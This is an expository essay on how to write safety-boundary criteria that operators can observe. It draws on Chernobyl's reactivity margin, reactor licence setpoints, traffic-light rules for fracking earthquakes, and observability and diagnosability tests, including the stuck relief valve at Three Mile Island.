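# Making a safety boundary observable in real time: how to write criteria that tell operators a line has been crossed

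## What a safety boundary is, and how one can be crossed unseen

A safety boundary separates the states in which engineers have shown or judged a system to be safe from all other states. For a nuclear reactor, the safe states are combinations of power, temperature, coolant flow and rod position. For software that acts on other computers, they are the actions it has permission to take. A system crosses the boundary when it leaves the safe states, whether or not anyone notices. A criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which observation counts as a crossing, who declares it and what happens next.

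Operators can rarely see a safety boundary directly, so they usually watch a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they can't measure. The proxy's usefulness depends largely on whether it tracks the danger and whether its value reaches the right people while they can still act. The proxy used at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 met neither condition.

### The reactivity margin at Chernobyl

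Unit 4 was an RBMK, a large Soviet reactor that used water to cool the fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons. Its operators held the chain reaction steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) was the extra reactivity (roughly, the push toward rising power) that would appear if operators withdrew every control and safety rod, measured in units of one standard rod's absorption. An ORM of 15 meant that all the rods in the core, many only partly inserted, together absorbed as much as 15 standard rods. The rules required an ORM of at least 15.

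The word "margin" in operating reactivity margin (ORM) is slightly misleading. In safety engineering, a margin is generally the distance between a setpoint, the measured value at which protective action starts, and a safety limit, the value beyond which protection is no longer assured. The ORM was a measured quantity with its own limit, and no value of it triggered protective action.

The main international account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its own 1986 report. The computer that calculated the operating reactivity margin (ORM) was about 50 metres from the control console. It collected some 4,000 measurements and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. The group found that the ORM value was "not conveniently available to the operator" and that the reactor's protection system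 did not use it.

On the night of the accident, the staff were about to test whether a turbine could briefly power pumps as it spun down without steam. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had been building up in the core, and the operators had compensated by pulling out control rods. By 01:00 the ORM was below 15. They pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and the first explosion came six or seven seconds later. A working computer might have calculated the ORM once or twice between 01:00 and the explosion, but this one became unreliable during the test. The advisory group thought the operator probably did not know the ORM during the critical part of the test, although he was probably aware that xenon was lowering it.

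The detection delay is the time from a crossing to the alert that reports it. Here there was no alert, so the delay had no upper bound. Engineers call this a missed crossing, and they call an alert without a crossing a false alarm.

The staff also understood only one of the three reasons the limit mattered. The core was 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, so large that distant parts of it behaved almost like separate reactors, and operators correctly believed that they needed 15 rods' worth of absorption to keep the power evenly spread. Second, steam bubbles in an RBMK's cooling water increase reactivity (the "void effect"), and this effect grew as the rods came out. Third, each shutdown rod carried a length of graphite below its absorbing section. When a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, and because graphite absorbs fewer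 neutrons than water, reactivity there rose before it fell.

A Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, cited post-accident calculations of how an emergency shutdown affected the reactor at different ORM values. At about 30 rods, the shutdown strongly slowed the reaction. At about 15, it reduced reactivity by less than one βeff (the delayed-neutron fraction, a common measure of reactivity) over the first six seconds. At 7 rods, it accelerated the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

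So an ORM of 15 was not particularly safe, and a count of rods was not a particularly good proxy for safety. Two cores with the same ORM can have their rods in very different places, and a rod helps in an emergency only if its absorbing tip is already where a small movement makes a large difference to reactivity. The staff apparently believed that an ORM of 15 was safe however the rods were arranged. The advisory group called this far from true and came to question the whole concept of the ORM. It still blamed the operators for rewriting the test conditions on the spot and for withdrawing almost all the rods to positions where they could not act quickly, which it thought any responsible staff should instinctively avoid.

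### Dyatlov's objection

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had drawn up the test programme, was in the control room that night and later spent almost four years in prison. He had an obvious interest in how investigators assigned blame, but his arguments are specific enough to check, and several of them hold up.

Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in November 1991, he said that the available device took about five minutes to make one measurement (less than the advisory group later stated) and was useless while conditions in the reactor were changing. No document told the staff that at a low ORM the protection system did the opposite of what it was meant to do. In a reply to INSAG-7 in the same magazine in September 1995, he complained that the designers and the international experts kept assigning more functions to this one parameter. It was supposed to provide room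 for manoeuvring and compensate for fuel burnup, as is normal in any reactor, but also to control the distribution of power, guarantee that the emergency protection worked and keep the void effect within limits.

He also put a number on the last of these. By then he accepted that the ORM had fallen to 8 rods, 7 below the limit, with "no means of observing" the fall. According to a published article that he cited, a change of 25 rods altered the void effect by 0.5 per cent. Seven rods therefore account for

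$$\frac{7}{25}\times 0.5\% = 0.14\%,$$

against a void effect that already stood at 2.5 to 3.0 per cent. The operators' lapse, on this reckoning, added about a twentieth to a hazard that the designers had built in.

The Shteynberg commission's data support Dyatlov here, since they show a large void effect even at the authorised values of 26 to 30 rods. But the calculation leaves out the effect of the shutdown rods, and the difference between an ORM of 15 and 7 looks serious once that is included. Dyatlov answered that properly designed rods never add reactivity as they enter the core, at any ORM, so no minimum should have been necessary. This is a strong argument about blame, but it doesn't show that crossing the limit was harmless in the actual reactor.

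Dyatlov also writes in his reply that after earlier emergency shutdowns, operators had sometimes noticed signals of excess power and of power rising too fast. Nobody could explain the signals, so the staff assumed they were false. Dyatlov came to believe that they showed real power surges caused by the protection system, and that the plant had been close to disaster several times. If he is right, the instruments had detected the hazard, but the staff had no rule that connected those signals with a boundary.

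### Drift toward a line that nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen, who worked for decades on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that accident investigators learn little by looking for the person who broke a rule. People at work almost never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever writes an instruction cannot foresee what else will be happening at the time. Civil servants can even disrupt their own office by following its rules exactly. Investigators can therefore easily find a violation after any accident.

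Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed that three boundaries limit people's freedom in how they do their work. The firm fails economically if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident. Management presses for efficiency, which moves work away from the economic boundary. Staff discover which methods take the least effort, which moves work away from the workload boundary. Together, these pressures move work toward the third boundary in small steps, without anyone deciding to go there. The steps come from everyday variation in how people do a job, which Rasmussen likened to the Brownian motion of gas molecules.

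Layered protection makes the migration hard to notice. Hazardous plants rely on "defence in depth", several independent safeguards, so that no single fault can cause a disaster. This also means that nothing happens when somebody weakens one safeguard. How dangerous a shortcut is depends on what other people have done to the other safeguards, which the person taking it usually cannot see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. A shipyard had added equipment, trucks came aboard overloaded, passenger numbers ran too high, and managers under time pressure had moved the ship to a berth that required a different docking procedure. Different departments and companies made these choices, and nobody involved saw the whole combination.

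Rasmussen's earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, compared this with driving through Paris at rush hour. Drivers survive because they see their mistakes at once and correct them. In a plant with layered defences, a mistake can go unnoticed for months, and he expected more benefit from shortening that time than from reducing the number of mistakes. As a rough calculation, suppose each of three independent safeguards develops a hidden fault at rate $\lambda$, and each fault goes unfound for a time $\tau$. When $\lambda\tau$ is small, all three are out of action together for a fraction of about $(\lambda\tau)^3$ of the time. If faults stay in place ten times as long, that fraction rises a thousandfold. The real fraction is probably higher, because the safeguards are not independent when the same pressure to save money acts on all of them.

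Rasmussen counted Chernobyl among his cases, and it fits, but there the boundary had also moved. The designers wanted to burn the fuel for longer, for economic reasons, so they allowed operators to remove fixed absorbers from the core as the fuel aged. This strengthened the void effect, so an operator who ran the reactor exactly as he had the year before could have been closer to the boundary.

### Why a known boundary can be safer than a wide margin

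Rasmussen doubted that keeping operations further from the safety boundary would be a lasting remedy for drift. He cited traffic research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes adapted their driving and offset the gain in safety. He added that a redesign can leave people worse off if it also makes the transition to loss of control more abrupt. Safety culture campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency, but only while someone keeps them going.

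He recommended identifying the boundary explicitly, making it visible to the people who work near it, and giving them opportunities to learn how to cope there. He suggested that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin. A wide margin looks like slack to people under pressure if they can't see its far edge. They use some of it, nothing happens, and they use a little more, without knowing how much remains. A visible boundary gives them the feedback that the Paris driver has. It may also save money, since the organisation no longer has to run "blind" on static and over-cautious safety factors, and this removes one motive for cutting into them.

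Rasmussen bases this argument on accident reports and traffic studies. He did not compare plants that had visible boundaries with plants that had wide margins, and his wording is cautious ("may be safer"). The argument also depends on two conditions that will often fail. First, someone must be able to find the boundary, which he thought feasible for tightly coupled technical plants but still a research problem for looser kinds of work. Second, people must have time to recover. They can't learn to cope with a boundary when a wrong action leads to an explosion in six or seven seconds. In such a system, they need both a visible boundary and some distance from it, with automatic protection in between. His argument therefore counts only against margins that nobody can measure.

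### The parts of a criterion

Making a boundary visible takes more than a number in a manual. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, gives a short list of what to specify for every condition that a runtime monitor (a component that checks a running system against a criterion) watches. The survey presents the list as good practice, with no experiment to support it, but the list also fits a Soviet reactor well. The middle column below follows Dyatlov's description of the operating rules and the IAEA account of the instruments.

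| Part of the criterion | What Chernobyl had in April 1986 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption or constraint monitored | Enough absorption in the core to keep the power evenly spread | Any mention of the void effect or of the shutdown rods |
| Signal and update rate | A calculated figure every 10 to 15 minutes | A display at the console, and a figure that stayed valid while conditions changed |
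| Threshold or decision rule | 26 rods and 15 rods | Any condition on where the rods stood |
| Response and its deadline | Below 26, ask permission to continue; below 15, shut down | A stated deadline, and a shutdown that was safe below the line |
| Authority | The chief engineer, for operation below 26 | An alarm or automatic trip to declare that the ORM had passed 15 |

The threshold is the most complete entry, which is probably typical. Numbers are easy to write down.

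The most disturbing problem is the required response. Operators had to shut the reactor down below 15 rods, but well below 15 rods the shutdown itself was dangerous. A faster computer alone would not have fixed this. The line should have been set further from the danger, so that the response began while the shutdown rods still worked. The robotics survey describes a similar problem, in which an immediate stop can cause harm when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. According to the survey, detection is useless once safe intervention is no longer feasible. Whoever writes a criterion therefore has to check that the prescribed action still works after the line is crossed and can finish in time.

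Monitors can also fail, through stale data, gaps in coverage or loss of service, and according to the survey, designers should specify what happens then. For a criterion, this means specifying a default action for when nobody can establish in time whether the system has crossed the line. Chernobyl had no such default, and in practice a missing reading counted as permission. After an unplanned drop in power at 00:28, the only rule that could have stopped the operators from raising it again was the ORM limit. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that nobody could measure the ORM at such low power, that from what the staff then knew it could not have been under 15, and that nothing therefore barred them from going on.

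Pre-commitment means fixing the criterion and the response in advance, so that nobody bargains over either while the situation unfolds. A written default is one way to do this. The crew that changed its test conditions at night, with the equipment ready and the reactor behaving oddly, was in a poor position to work out a default from first principles.

### Three questions to keep apart

The Chernobyl limit failed in several ways at once, and people who argue about it tend to treat them as one failure. It helps to ask separately whether a limit is in the right place, whether operators can see when it has been crossed, and whether anyone acts when it is.

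The first question is about the hazard, and answering it takes physics, testing and analysis. A display can't replace them. Operators who saw an ORM of 16 on a perfect instrument would have been reassured, even though the reactor's shutdown system was already weak.

The second concerns measurement. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A crossing is observable if someone can infer it from the available measurements within a stated time. The time limit matters because investigators can eventually reconstruct almost any crossing, though even then they may disagree. The computer recorded a minimum ORM of 13.2 rods on 25 April, the day before the accident, and the Soviet reports count several hours of that day as a violation. Dyatlov maintained that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted automatic control rods and that the true figure was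 at least 15.

The third question is about people and organisations, or about the automatic device that stands in for them. Rasmussen asked whether every decision-maker in a system had the right objectives, accurate information, the capability to respond, and the commitment to do so. Of these, only accurate information depends on instruments. An airline pilot who sees that an approach is unstable and lands anyway has a well-placed line and can see it clearly. It's hard to say how the staff at Chernobyl would have acted on a reliable reading. On 25 April they kept the reactor running despite a reading below the limit, but they may have had grounds to distrust that reading.

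After the accident, the authorities moved the safety boundary by raising the minimum ORM from 15 to 30 rods. To shorten the detection delay, they had the computer recalculate the ORM every 5 minutes and planned a display on the control board. They also planned a signal that would shut the reactor down at the limit without an operator's decision. The IAEA group also heard that engineers had replaced the rods with a design that left no water column beneath them and had installed a fast shutdown system that acts in less than 2.5 seconds. These last two changes reduced the hazard itself, so safety depended less on watching the boundary. Dyatlov thought they should have been made before the reactor ever ran.

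## Choosing the line and the margin before it

Engineers usually set a safety limit by working backwards from the harm, such as a burst vessel or a cracked house. They pick a variable that tracks the harm and set the limit on it. The setpoint must then be far enough before the limit to allow for response time and instrument error. The Chernobyl limit left too little margin for these.

### Three layers in a reactor licence

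American reactor licences divide this work into layers. *Technical specifications* (section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dating from 1968) requires applicants for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to propose such specifications and derive them from the plant's safety analysis.

| Layer | What it protects | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit: a bound on an important process variable | The physical barriers that keep radioactive material in | Shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, establish the cause, and stay shut down until the NRC authorises a restart |
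| Limiting safety system setting: the value at which an automatic device acts | The safety limit | Let the automatic action run. If the device does not work as required, take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown, then notify the NRC and review the failure |
| Limiting condition for operation: the lowest equipment performance that safe operation requires | The starting conditions and equipment that the safety analysis relies on | Shut down, or follow a remedy that the licence permits until the plant meets the condition again |

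The limiting safety system setting is the setpoint at which automatic protection should start. Where a variable has a safety limit, the setting must allow that protection to correct the problem before the variable reaches the limit. Passing the setting is therefore not a failure in itself. If the variable passes the safety limit, protection has failed or come too late, and the company can no longer decide on its own when to restart.

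The third layer covers equipment as well as process variables, including the control-room instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor's coolant boundary. A plant that loses those instruments has to shut down or follow a set remedy, even if nothing else is wrong. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text on boiling water reactors, describes how licences present these conditions to operators in three columns, which list the condition, the required action and the time allowed to complete it. A general specification applies when the plant can't complete the listed actions, or when something has to be done and no guidance exists.

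The manual also has a good example of two limits on one variable. If a bundle of fuel rods produces too much power, the water around it may stop cooling it properly. The critical power ratio is the power at which this might happen divided by the bundle's actual power, so a higher ratio is safer. The licence sets a safety limit on the lowest ratio in the core and a stricter limit for everyday operation. The gap between them covers how far the ratio could fall during a sudden change in pressure, so a plant that respects the everyday limit can go through the worst pressure change in the analysis without the ratio falling below the safety limit.

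Sometimes nobody can measure the variable that matters. In pressurised water reactors, the other common American type, operators have no way to measure fuel temperature. According to the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, which contain draft staff replies from about 2015 with no regulatory standing, analysts instead set "analytical limits" on variables that instruments can measure. They then show that the fuel will stay within its own limit if protective action starts before the plant passes these analytical limits. The staff accepted that a plant could probably pass an analytical limit without damage to the fuel, but they thought it unreasonable to rely on this extra margin because nobody had quantified it and the plant might not behave linearly beyond the limit. Rasmussen's worry about margins whose far edge can't be seen applies here too.

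The American rule treats plants that reprocess spent fuel differently. When such a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must take the stated corrective action or shut down the affected part of the process, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". The reactor rule has no such exception. It is based on the assumption that shutdown is always safer, which has to be established for each design, as the RBMK showed.

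### A worked setpoint

The following numbers are invented. A vessel has a safety limit of 120 bar. In the worst case that the analysts have studied, pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second, and the protective system needs 4 seconds to stop the rise. Action must therefore start by

$$120 - 0.5\times 4 = 118 \text{ bar}.$$

The 4 seconds have to include everything between the real change in pressure and the end of the rise. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide the agency never issued, lists delays in the line that carries pressure to the sensor, delays in the physical process, and the time equipment such as a large gate valve takes to move.

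A perfect instrument could have its setpoint at 118 bar. This one has three sources of error: up to 1.0 bar from calibration, 0.8 from the temperature of the room and 0.6 from drift, the slow change in an instrument's reading between calibrations. If the errors are independent, the engineer can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares ("root-sum-square"):

$$\sqrt{1.0^2+0.8^2+0.6^2}=\sqrt{2.00}\approx 1.41 \text{ bar},$$

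which gives a setpoint of about 116.6 bar. Simple addition gives 2.4 bar and a setpoint of 115.6.

A difference of one bar matters more when normal operation is considered. Suppose pressure in normal operation peaks at 115 bar. The NRC's draft distinguishes the setpoint, a fixed number, from the "trippoint", the true pressure at which the device acts on a given day. Nobody knows the trippoint exactly because of measurement error. If each of the three error figures covers 95% of cases, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the trippoint will be within 1.41 bar of the setpoint 95% of the time.

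With the setpoint at 116.6 bar, that range runs from 115.2 to 118.0 bar, just above normal operating pressure. Lowering the setpoint to 115.6 bar shifts the range to between 114.2 and 117.0 bar, and raises the chance that the trip point is below 115 bar from about 1% to about 20%. If it is below 115 bar, the plant will shut down needlessly at a pressure it reaches routinely. Operators who experience these shutdowns repeatedly will probably press for a higher setpoint or learn to distrust the alarm.

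With the root-sum-square setpoint, there is a 2.5% chance that action starts above 118 bar, because half of the remaining 5% of errors lie on the dangerous side. Pressure then crosses the safety limit only if it is also rising at close to the fastest analysed rate and the response takes the full 4 seconds.

### When errors may partly cancel

Root-sum-square gives a smaller total because independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once. An engineer who uses it is claiming that the errors really are independent, and the claim can be wrong. Suppose the technician's test equipment is also sensitive to room temperature, so that a hot day pushes the calibration error and the temperature error the same way. Those two errors then have to go in as a sum of 1.8 bar, and only the drift combines by squares:

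$$\sqrt{1.8^2+0.6^2}\approx 1.90 \text{ bar}.$$

The setpoint falls to 116.1.

The 2014 draft accepted root-sum-square only for errors that are statistically independent and either follow a normal distribution or fit inside one. The guide the NRC did issue, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard that takes a broadly similar approach. Under that standard, analysts may add errors that are dependent, non-random or not normally distributed, or combine them by another method they can justify statistically. The International Society of Automation (ISA), which publishes the standard, lists it as reaffirmed in 2025.

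How to account for drift has been more disputed. The NRC reports that it and outside parties discussed a transmitter whose maker promises drift of no more than 0.25% of its range in six months, but which the plant will leave in service for 24 months. Adding the drift over four six-month periods gives 1.0%, while treating the periods as independent gives 0.5%. The 2014 draft favoured addition, which seems the safer choice unless data show otherwise, because an instrument that has drifted upwards for six months may well continue to do so.

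The error figures are estimates, often from small samples. Under the standard, the analyst must normally be 95% confident that each random error figure covers at least 95% of actual errors (the "95/95" criterion). The fewer the measurements, the wider the figure has to be. The NRC received more than 600 comments on the 2014 draft. Several commenters said that strict use of 95/95 would produce allowances larger than the room available, so that plants would often shut down needlessly or be unable to run normally at all. In their unissued replies, the NRC's staff accepted that manufacturers often can't supply the data and called 95/95 a desirable goal rather than a necessary condition. They refused to drop it because weaker data would probably understate the error.

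Both sides had a point, but the commenters' complaint is about how the plant runs and is not evidence of how accurate its instruments are. If a margin that reflects the instruments' actual accuracy overlaps the plant's normal operating range, the plant has a design problem. The NRC's draft suggested different instruments, better test equipment or more frequent calibration, and said that engineers should strongly avoid simply shrinking the margin.

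In the invented example, money is probably better spent on a faster response than on reducing the largest error. Halving that error, from 1.0 to 0.5 bar, raises the root-sum-square setpoint by only 0.3 bar, because the other two errors remain. Halving the response time to 2 seconds raises it by 1 bar. The plant could also run at a lower pressure.

### When the hazard keeps growing after the stop

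The pressure example is based on a hazard that stops growing once the response takes effect. The hazard from hydraulic fracturing can keep growing. Fracturing forces fluid into rock at high pressure to open cracks, usually to release gas, but it can also make existing faults slip and cause earthquakes. Because the fluid stays in the rock after the operator switches off the pumps, a larger earthquake may follow.

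Regulators mostly rely on traffic-light schemes. Under a green light the operator works normally, under yellow it acts to reduce the shaking, and under red it stops. Bommer and colleagues developed the first such scheme for a geothermal project in El Salvador and described it in 2006.

Verdon and Bommer (2020), in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?*, reduce the design to three decisions: which consequences to avoid, which measurement best indicates the risk of them, and which value of that measurement keeps the risk acceptable. They found that schemes often leave the first decision unstated. The second is difficult. Damage depends on how fast the ground moves at a particular building, which favours a threshold on ground velocity, but a passing lorry can also shake a sensor, and the strongest shaking may occur where there is no sensor. A geothermal project in Helsinki therefore combined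 ground velocity with magnitude. Its amber light came on if an event of at least magnitude 1.0 produced 1 mm per second of ground motion at any sensor, or if any event reached magnitude 1.2. The red light came on at magnitude 2.1, regardless of ground velocity.

Britain introduced its scheme after fracturing at the Preese Hall well caused a magnitude 2.3 earthquake near Blackpool in 2011. *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* (Schultz, Baptie and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule that came out of the inquiry that followed. At local magnitude 0.5, the operator had to stop injecting, lower the pressure in the well, check that the well was intact and wait 18 hours. It then needed the regulator's approval to continue.

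The rule had its first practical test at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool, in late 2018. Fracturing the first well caused six earthquakes above magnitude 0.5, and some people nearby felt the largest, which was about magnitude 1.6. The operator fractured a second well in August 2019. On 26 August, more than 72 hours after the last injection, people near the epicentre strongly felt a magnitude 2.9 earthquake. The operator abandoned the well after 7 of its 47 planned stages, and the government imposed a moratorium from 2 November.

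Each unit of local magnitude represents a tenfold increase in the amplitude recorded by a seismograph at the same distance. The August earthquake was 2.4 units above the red-light threshold, or about 250 times the amplitude. Every red-light event at the second well came after a stage of pumping had ended, so the rule could hold back the next stage but could do nothing about the fluid already underground.

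### How far earthquakes overshoot

Verdon and Bommer used earthquake records from fracturing sites in the United States, Canada, Britain and China to check two assumptions behind traffic light schemes. The first is that magnitudes climb gradually, so that yellow comes before red and red before anything harmful. The second is that magnitudes don't rise much after pumping stops. In most cases, the jump from earlier events to a larger one was less than 2 magnitude units. In a quarter of cases, the magnitude increased after pumping stopped, usually within a few days and by at most 1.6 units. They concluded that a red light may need to be set as much as 2 units below the magnitude the scheme is meant to prevent.

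These 2 units serve the same purpose as the 3.4 bar between setpoint and safety limit in the pressure example. But they are based on past cases, and nobody has shown that a sequence can't exceed them. Jumps and late growth can also add up, since the first event to trigger the red light may already be well above its threshold and the sequence can then grow further after the stop.

A simple model explains why late growth is common but large late growth is rare. Suppose that a share $p$ of a sequence's earthquakes comes after the stop, and that every earthquake draws its size from the same distribution, in which each extra unit of magnitude makes events $10^b$ times rarer. Then the chance that the largest late event exceeds the largest earlier one by more than $x$ units is roughly

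$$P(\Delta M > x)=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,10^{bx}}.$$

Schultz and colleagues, who use a model of this type, assume that on average 77% of earthquakes happen during injection and that $b$ is about 1.05. With $p$ fixed at 0.23, the chance of any increase after the stop is 23%, of more than 1 unit 2.6%, and of more than 2 units about 0.2%. Schultz and colleagues let $p$ and $b$ vary, which makes large increases somewhat more likely. The 23% is close to Verdon and Bommer's one case in four, but this is weak confirmation because the 77% comes partly from Verdon and Bommer's data.

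### Was the British red light too low?

The gas industry objected that magnitude 0.5 was far too low. People can't normally feel an earthquake that small, and it does no damage, so the rule interrupted work when nobody had been harmed. Other places were more permissive. In Alberta, even the yellow light didn't come on until magnitude 2, according to the CSEG Recorder's *Ranking operation scenarios for effective mitigation of hydraulic fracture*.

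The reply is that critics judged the red light as a safety limit when it was a setpoint. Stopping work at magnitude 0.5 does not require believing that an event of that size is harmful. If magnitudes can rise by 2 units, a red light at 0.5 is about right for avoiding an earthquake of 2.5. Preston New Road still produced a larger one, and a higher red light would have allowed more pumping before the stop.

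But this reply works only if 2.5 is the right magnitude to avoid, and that depends on who lives nearby. Schultz and colleagues tried to calculate where the red light should be set. They simulated the earthquakes that might follow a red light at different places in Britain, then estimated how many households would find the shaking a nuisance, how many would suffer damage, and how likely a person was to die in a collapsing building. They based the levels the public would tolerate on the estimated effects of the 2.9 earthquake and two smaller ones, of 2.1 and 1.6, at the same well. The resulting red lights range from 1.2 to 2.5, depending mainly on population density. These thresholds were determined by nuisance and damage, since considering only the risk of death would have led to higher ones.

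All of these values are above 0.5, so the industry was probably right about the number, though its argument about harmless tremors doesn't show this. The calculation also has weak points. It relies on the reaction to three earthquakes at one site to estimate a whole country's tolerance. And under the 2-unit rule, a red light at 1.2 still allows for an earthquake of about 3.2, larger than the one that led to the moratorium. Whoever adopts the higher threshold accepts some chance of such an earthquake, and should say so before drilling starts.

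### One line or several

A traffic light system adds a caution line before the stop line, and reactor licences do something similar with their operating conditions. Stopping is expensive, so people resist a stop line that is far from the danger. They are more likely to accept an early line that requires less, such as a slower rate of injection or a closer look at the data. At Alberta's yellow light, the operator had to carry out a plan for reducing further earthquakes, and the CSEG Recorder article points out that such a plan should already exist when the light comes on. Some operators set stricter alert levels of their own to stay clear of the regulator's.

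A caution line helps only if the response to it can take effect before the system reaches the stop line. In the pressure example, the caution alarm at 115.8 bar is 0.8 bar below the setpoint. If pressure rises by 0.01 bar per second, the operator has 80 seconds to find a stuck valve. At 0.5 bar per second, the operator has 1.6 seconds, which is too little time to find it. The automatic setpoint therefore has to protect the vessel without relying on the caution alarm.

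A sequence of earthquakes can jump straight from green to red without giving operators any caution, and a wider gap between amber and red makes this less likely. Verdon and Bommer report a proposal from Schultz and colleagues to set the red light where shaking becomes a nuisance, which leaves a margin before damage, and the amber light 2 magnitude units lower. With that gap, the British red light of 0.5 would have put amber at −1.5 (magnitudes can be negative). Only sensitive instruments near the well would reliably record such a small event, so there was little room for a useful warning below red. A red light at 2.0 would leave room for an amber light at 0, but on the 2-unit rule it would protect only against earthquakes of about magnitude 4.

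Each extra line also needs its own definition. The geothermal scheme at Basel had four levels (green, yellow, orange and red), each with a magnitude and a ground velocity. Verdon and Bommer note that the scheme did not specify whether an event had to exceed both values or only one. If an event's magnitude was over the orange line but its velocity was under it, an operator could have argued for either orange or a lower level.

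## Testing whether a crossing can be observed at all

Even a well-placed line with a generous margin is useless if the readings are the same on both sides of it. Engineers can often check for this on paper before building the system. Control theory has a test for quantities that vary smoothly, the theory of discrete-event systems has one for hidden faults, and runtime verification has one for the wording of rules. In effect, each test searches for two histories that produce identical readings, although the system crosses the boundary in only one of them. If such a pair exists, no software that relies on these readings can show the operator which history occurred.

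### A position fence and a speedometer

Suppose a vehicle runs along a straight track and must not pass a fence at 100 metres. Its state consists of two numbers, position $p$ and velocity $v$, and to keep things simple the velocity is constant. Control engineers write this as

$$\dot{x}=Ax,\qquad y=Cx,\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}p\\v\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix $A$ describes that change: position changes at rate $v$, and velocity stays the same. The matrix $C$ describes what the instrument measures, and $y$ is the reading.

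The system is observable, in the sense that the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced, if someone who knows $A$ and $C$ can work out the state from the readings. A reading gives $Cx$. The rate at which the reading changes gives $CAx$, the rate at which that rate changes gives $CA^2x$, and so on. For a state with $n$ numbers, the first $n$ of these contain all the information there is. Engineers therefore stack them into one matrix,

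$$\mathcal{O}=\begin{pmatrix}C\\CA\\\vdots\\CA^{n-1}\end{pmatrix},$$

and compute its rank, which is the number of independent rows. The system is observable exactly when the rank is $n$.

With only a speedometer, $C=(0\;\;1)$ and $CA=(0\;\;0)$. With only a position sensor, $C=(1\;\;0)$ and $CA=(0\;\;1)$. So

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{speed}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\text{ has rank }1,\qquad \mathcal{O}_{\text{position}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\text{ has rank }2.$$

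Velocity can be calculated from the position sensor's readings, as the rate at which they change, but position can't be calculated from the speedometer's readings alone. If two vehicles start at 90 and 50 metres and both speedometers read a constant 2 metres per second, then after ten seconds the first vehicle is at 110 metres, past the fence, and the second is at 70, still short of it.

A criterion doesn't always need full observability. If the boundary were a speed limit, the speedometer would be enough, even though the rank is only 1. To test a boundary on a single quantity, we write that quantity as a row $L$ and add it to the bottom of $\mathcal{O}$. The instruments are enough to determine the quantity if and only if the extra row leaves the rank unchanged. For velocity, $L=(0\;\;1)$ and the rank stays at 1. For position, $L=(1\;\;0)$ and the rank rises to 2, so we can't determine position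 from the speedometer.

Navigators can work out their position from speed and time, but only if they also know where they started, which a speedometer does not measure. Errors in the calculated position also build up over time. If the speedometer reads 0.1 metres per second too low, the position is wrong by 6 metres after a minute and by 60 metres after ten. A criterion that relies on this method needs a rule for how often someone must measure the position directly.

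An instrument can pass the rank test and still be of little use in practice, because the test doesn't measure how strongly the readings depend on the state. Suppose the speedometer responds very slightly to position, so that $C=(0.001\;\;1)$. The rank is now 2, so position is formally observable. But a difference of 10 metres changes the reading by only 0.01 metres per second, which ordinary measurement noise would hide. The rank test is therefore better for ruling instruments out than for approving them.

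### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Many crossings are single events, such as a valve sticking. Engineers describe these with discrete-event models, in which a system moves between distinct states and the observer sees only some of the events. They usually treat a fault as an event the observer can't see directly, because a visible fault would not need to be inferred.

Meera Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for discrete-event systems in 1995. A system is diagnosable if an observer can identify a fault from the observations within a bounded number of events (*Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems*, 2023). To identify the fault, every other run that fits the same observations must also contain it once the bound has passed (*A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors*, 2022).

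The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how a system can fail this test. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Pressure in the circuit rose and a relief valve opened, as it should. According to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A*, issued a week later, the valve then failed to close. Coolant escaped through it until the operators shut a second valve downstream, about two hours and 22 minutes later according to the news site BTW Media.

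A lamp in the control room indicated that the electrical system had commanded the valve to close, but there was no indicator of the valve's actual position. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists this among the root causes in its summary of the accident and says that a command to close is "not an adequate proxy".

| Instrument | Reading if the valve closes | Reading if the valve sticks open |
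|---|---|---|
| Lamp wired to the command | Close command sent | Close command sent |
| Sensor on the valve itself | Open, then closed | Open, and still open |
| Flow meter in the discharge pipe | Flow, then none | Flow continues |

A standard way to check diagnosability is to run two copies of the model side by side, one with the fault and one without, and allow only steps that give both the same observations. If the pair can continue forever, the system isn't diagnosable. With the lamp alone, the pair reaches "valve closed, valve stuck open" as soon as the command goes out, and no later observation distinguishes the two copies. With a sensor on the valve, the readings differ as soon as the valve should have finished moving.

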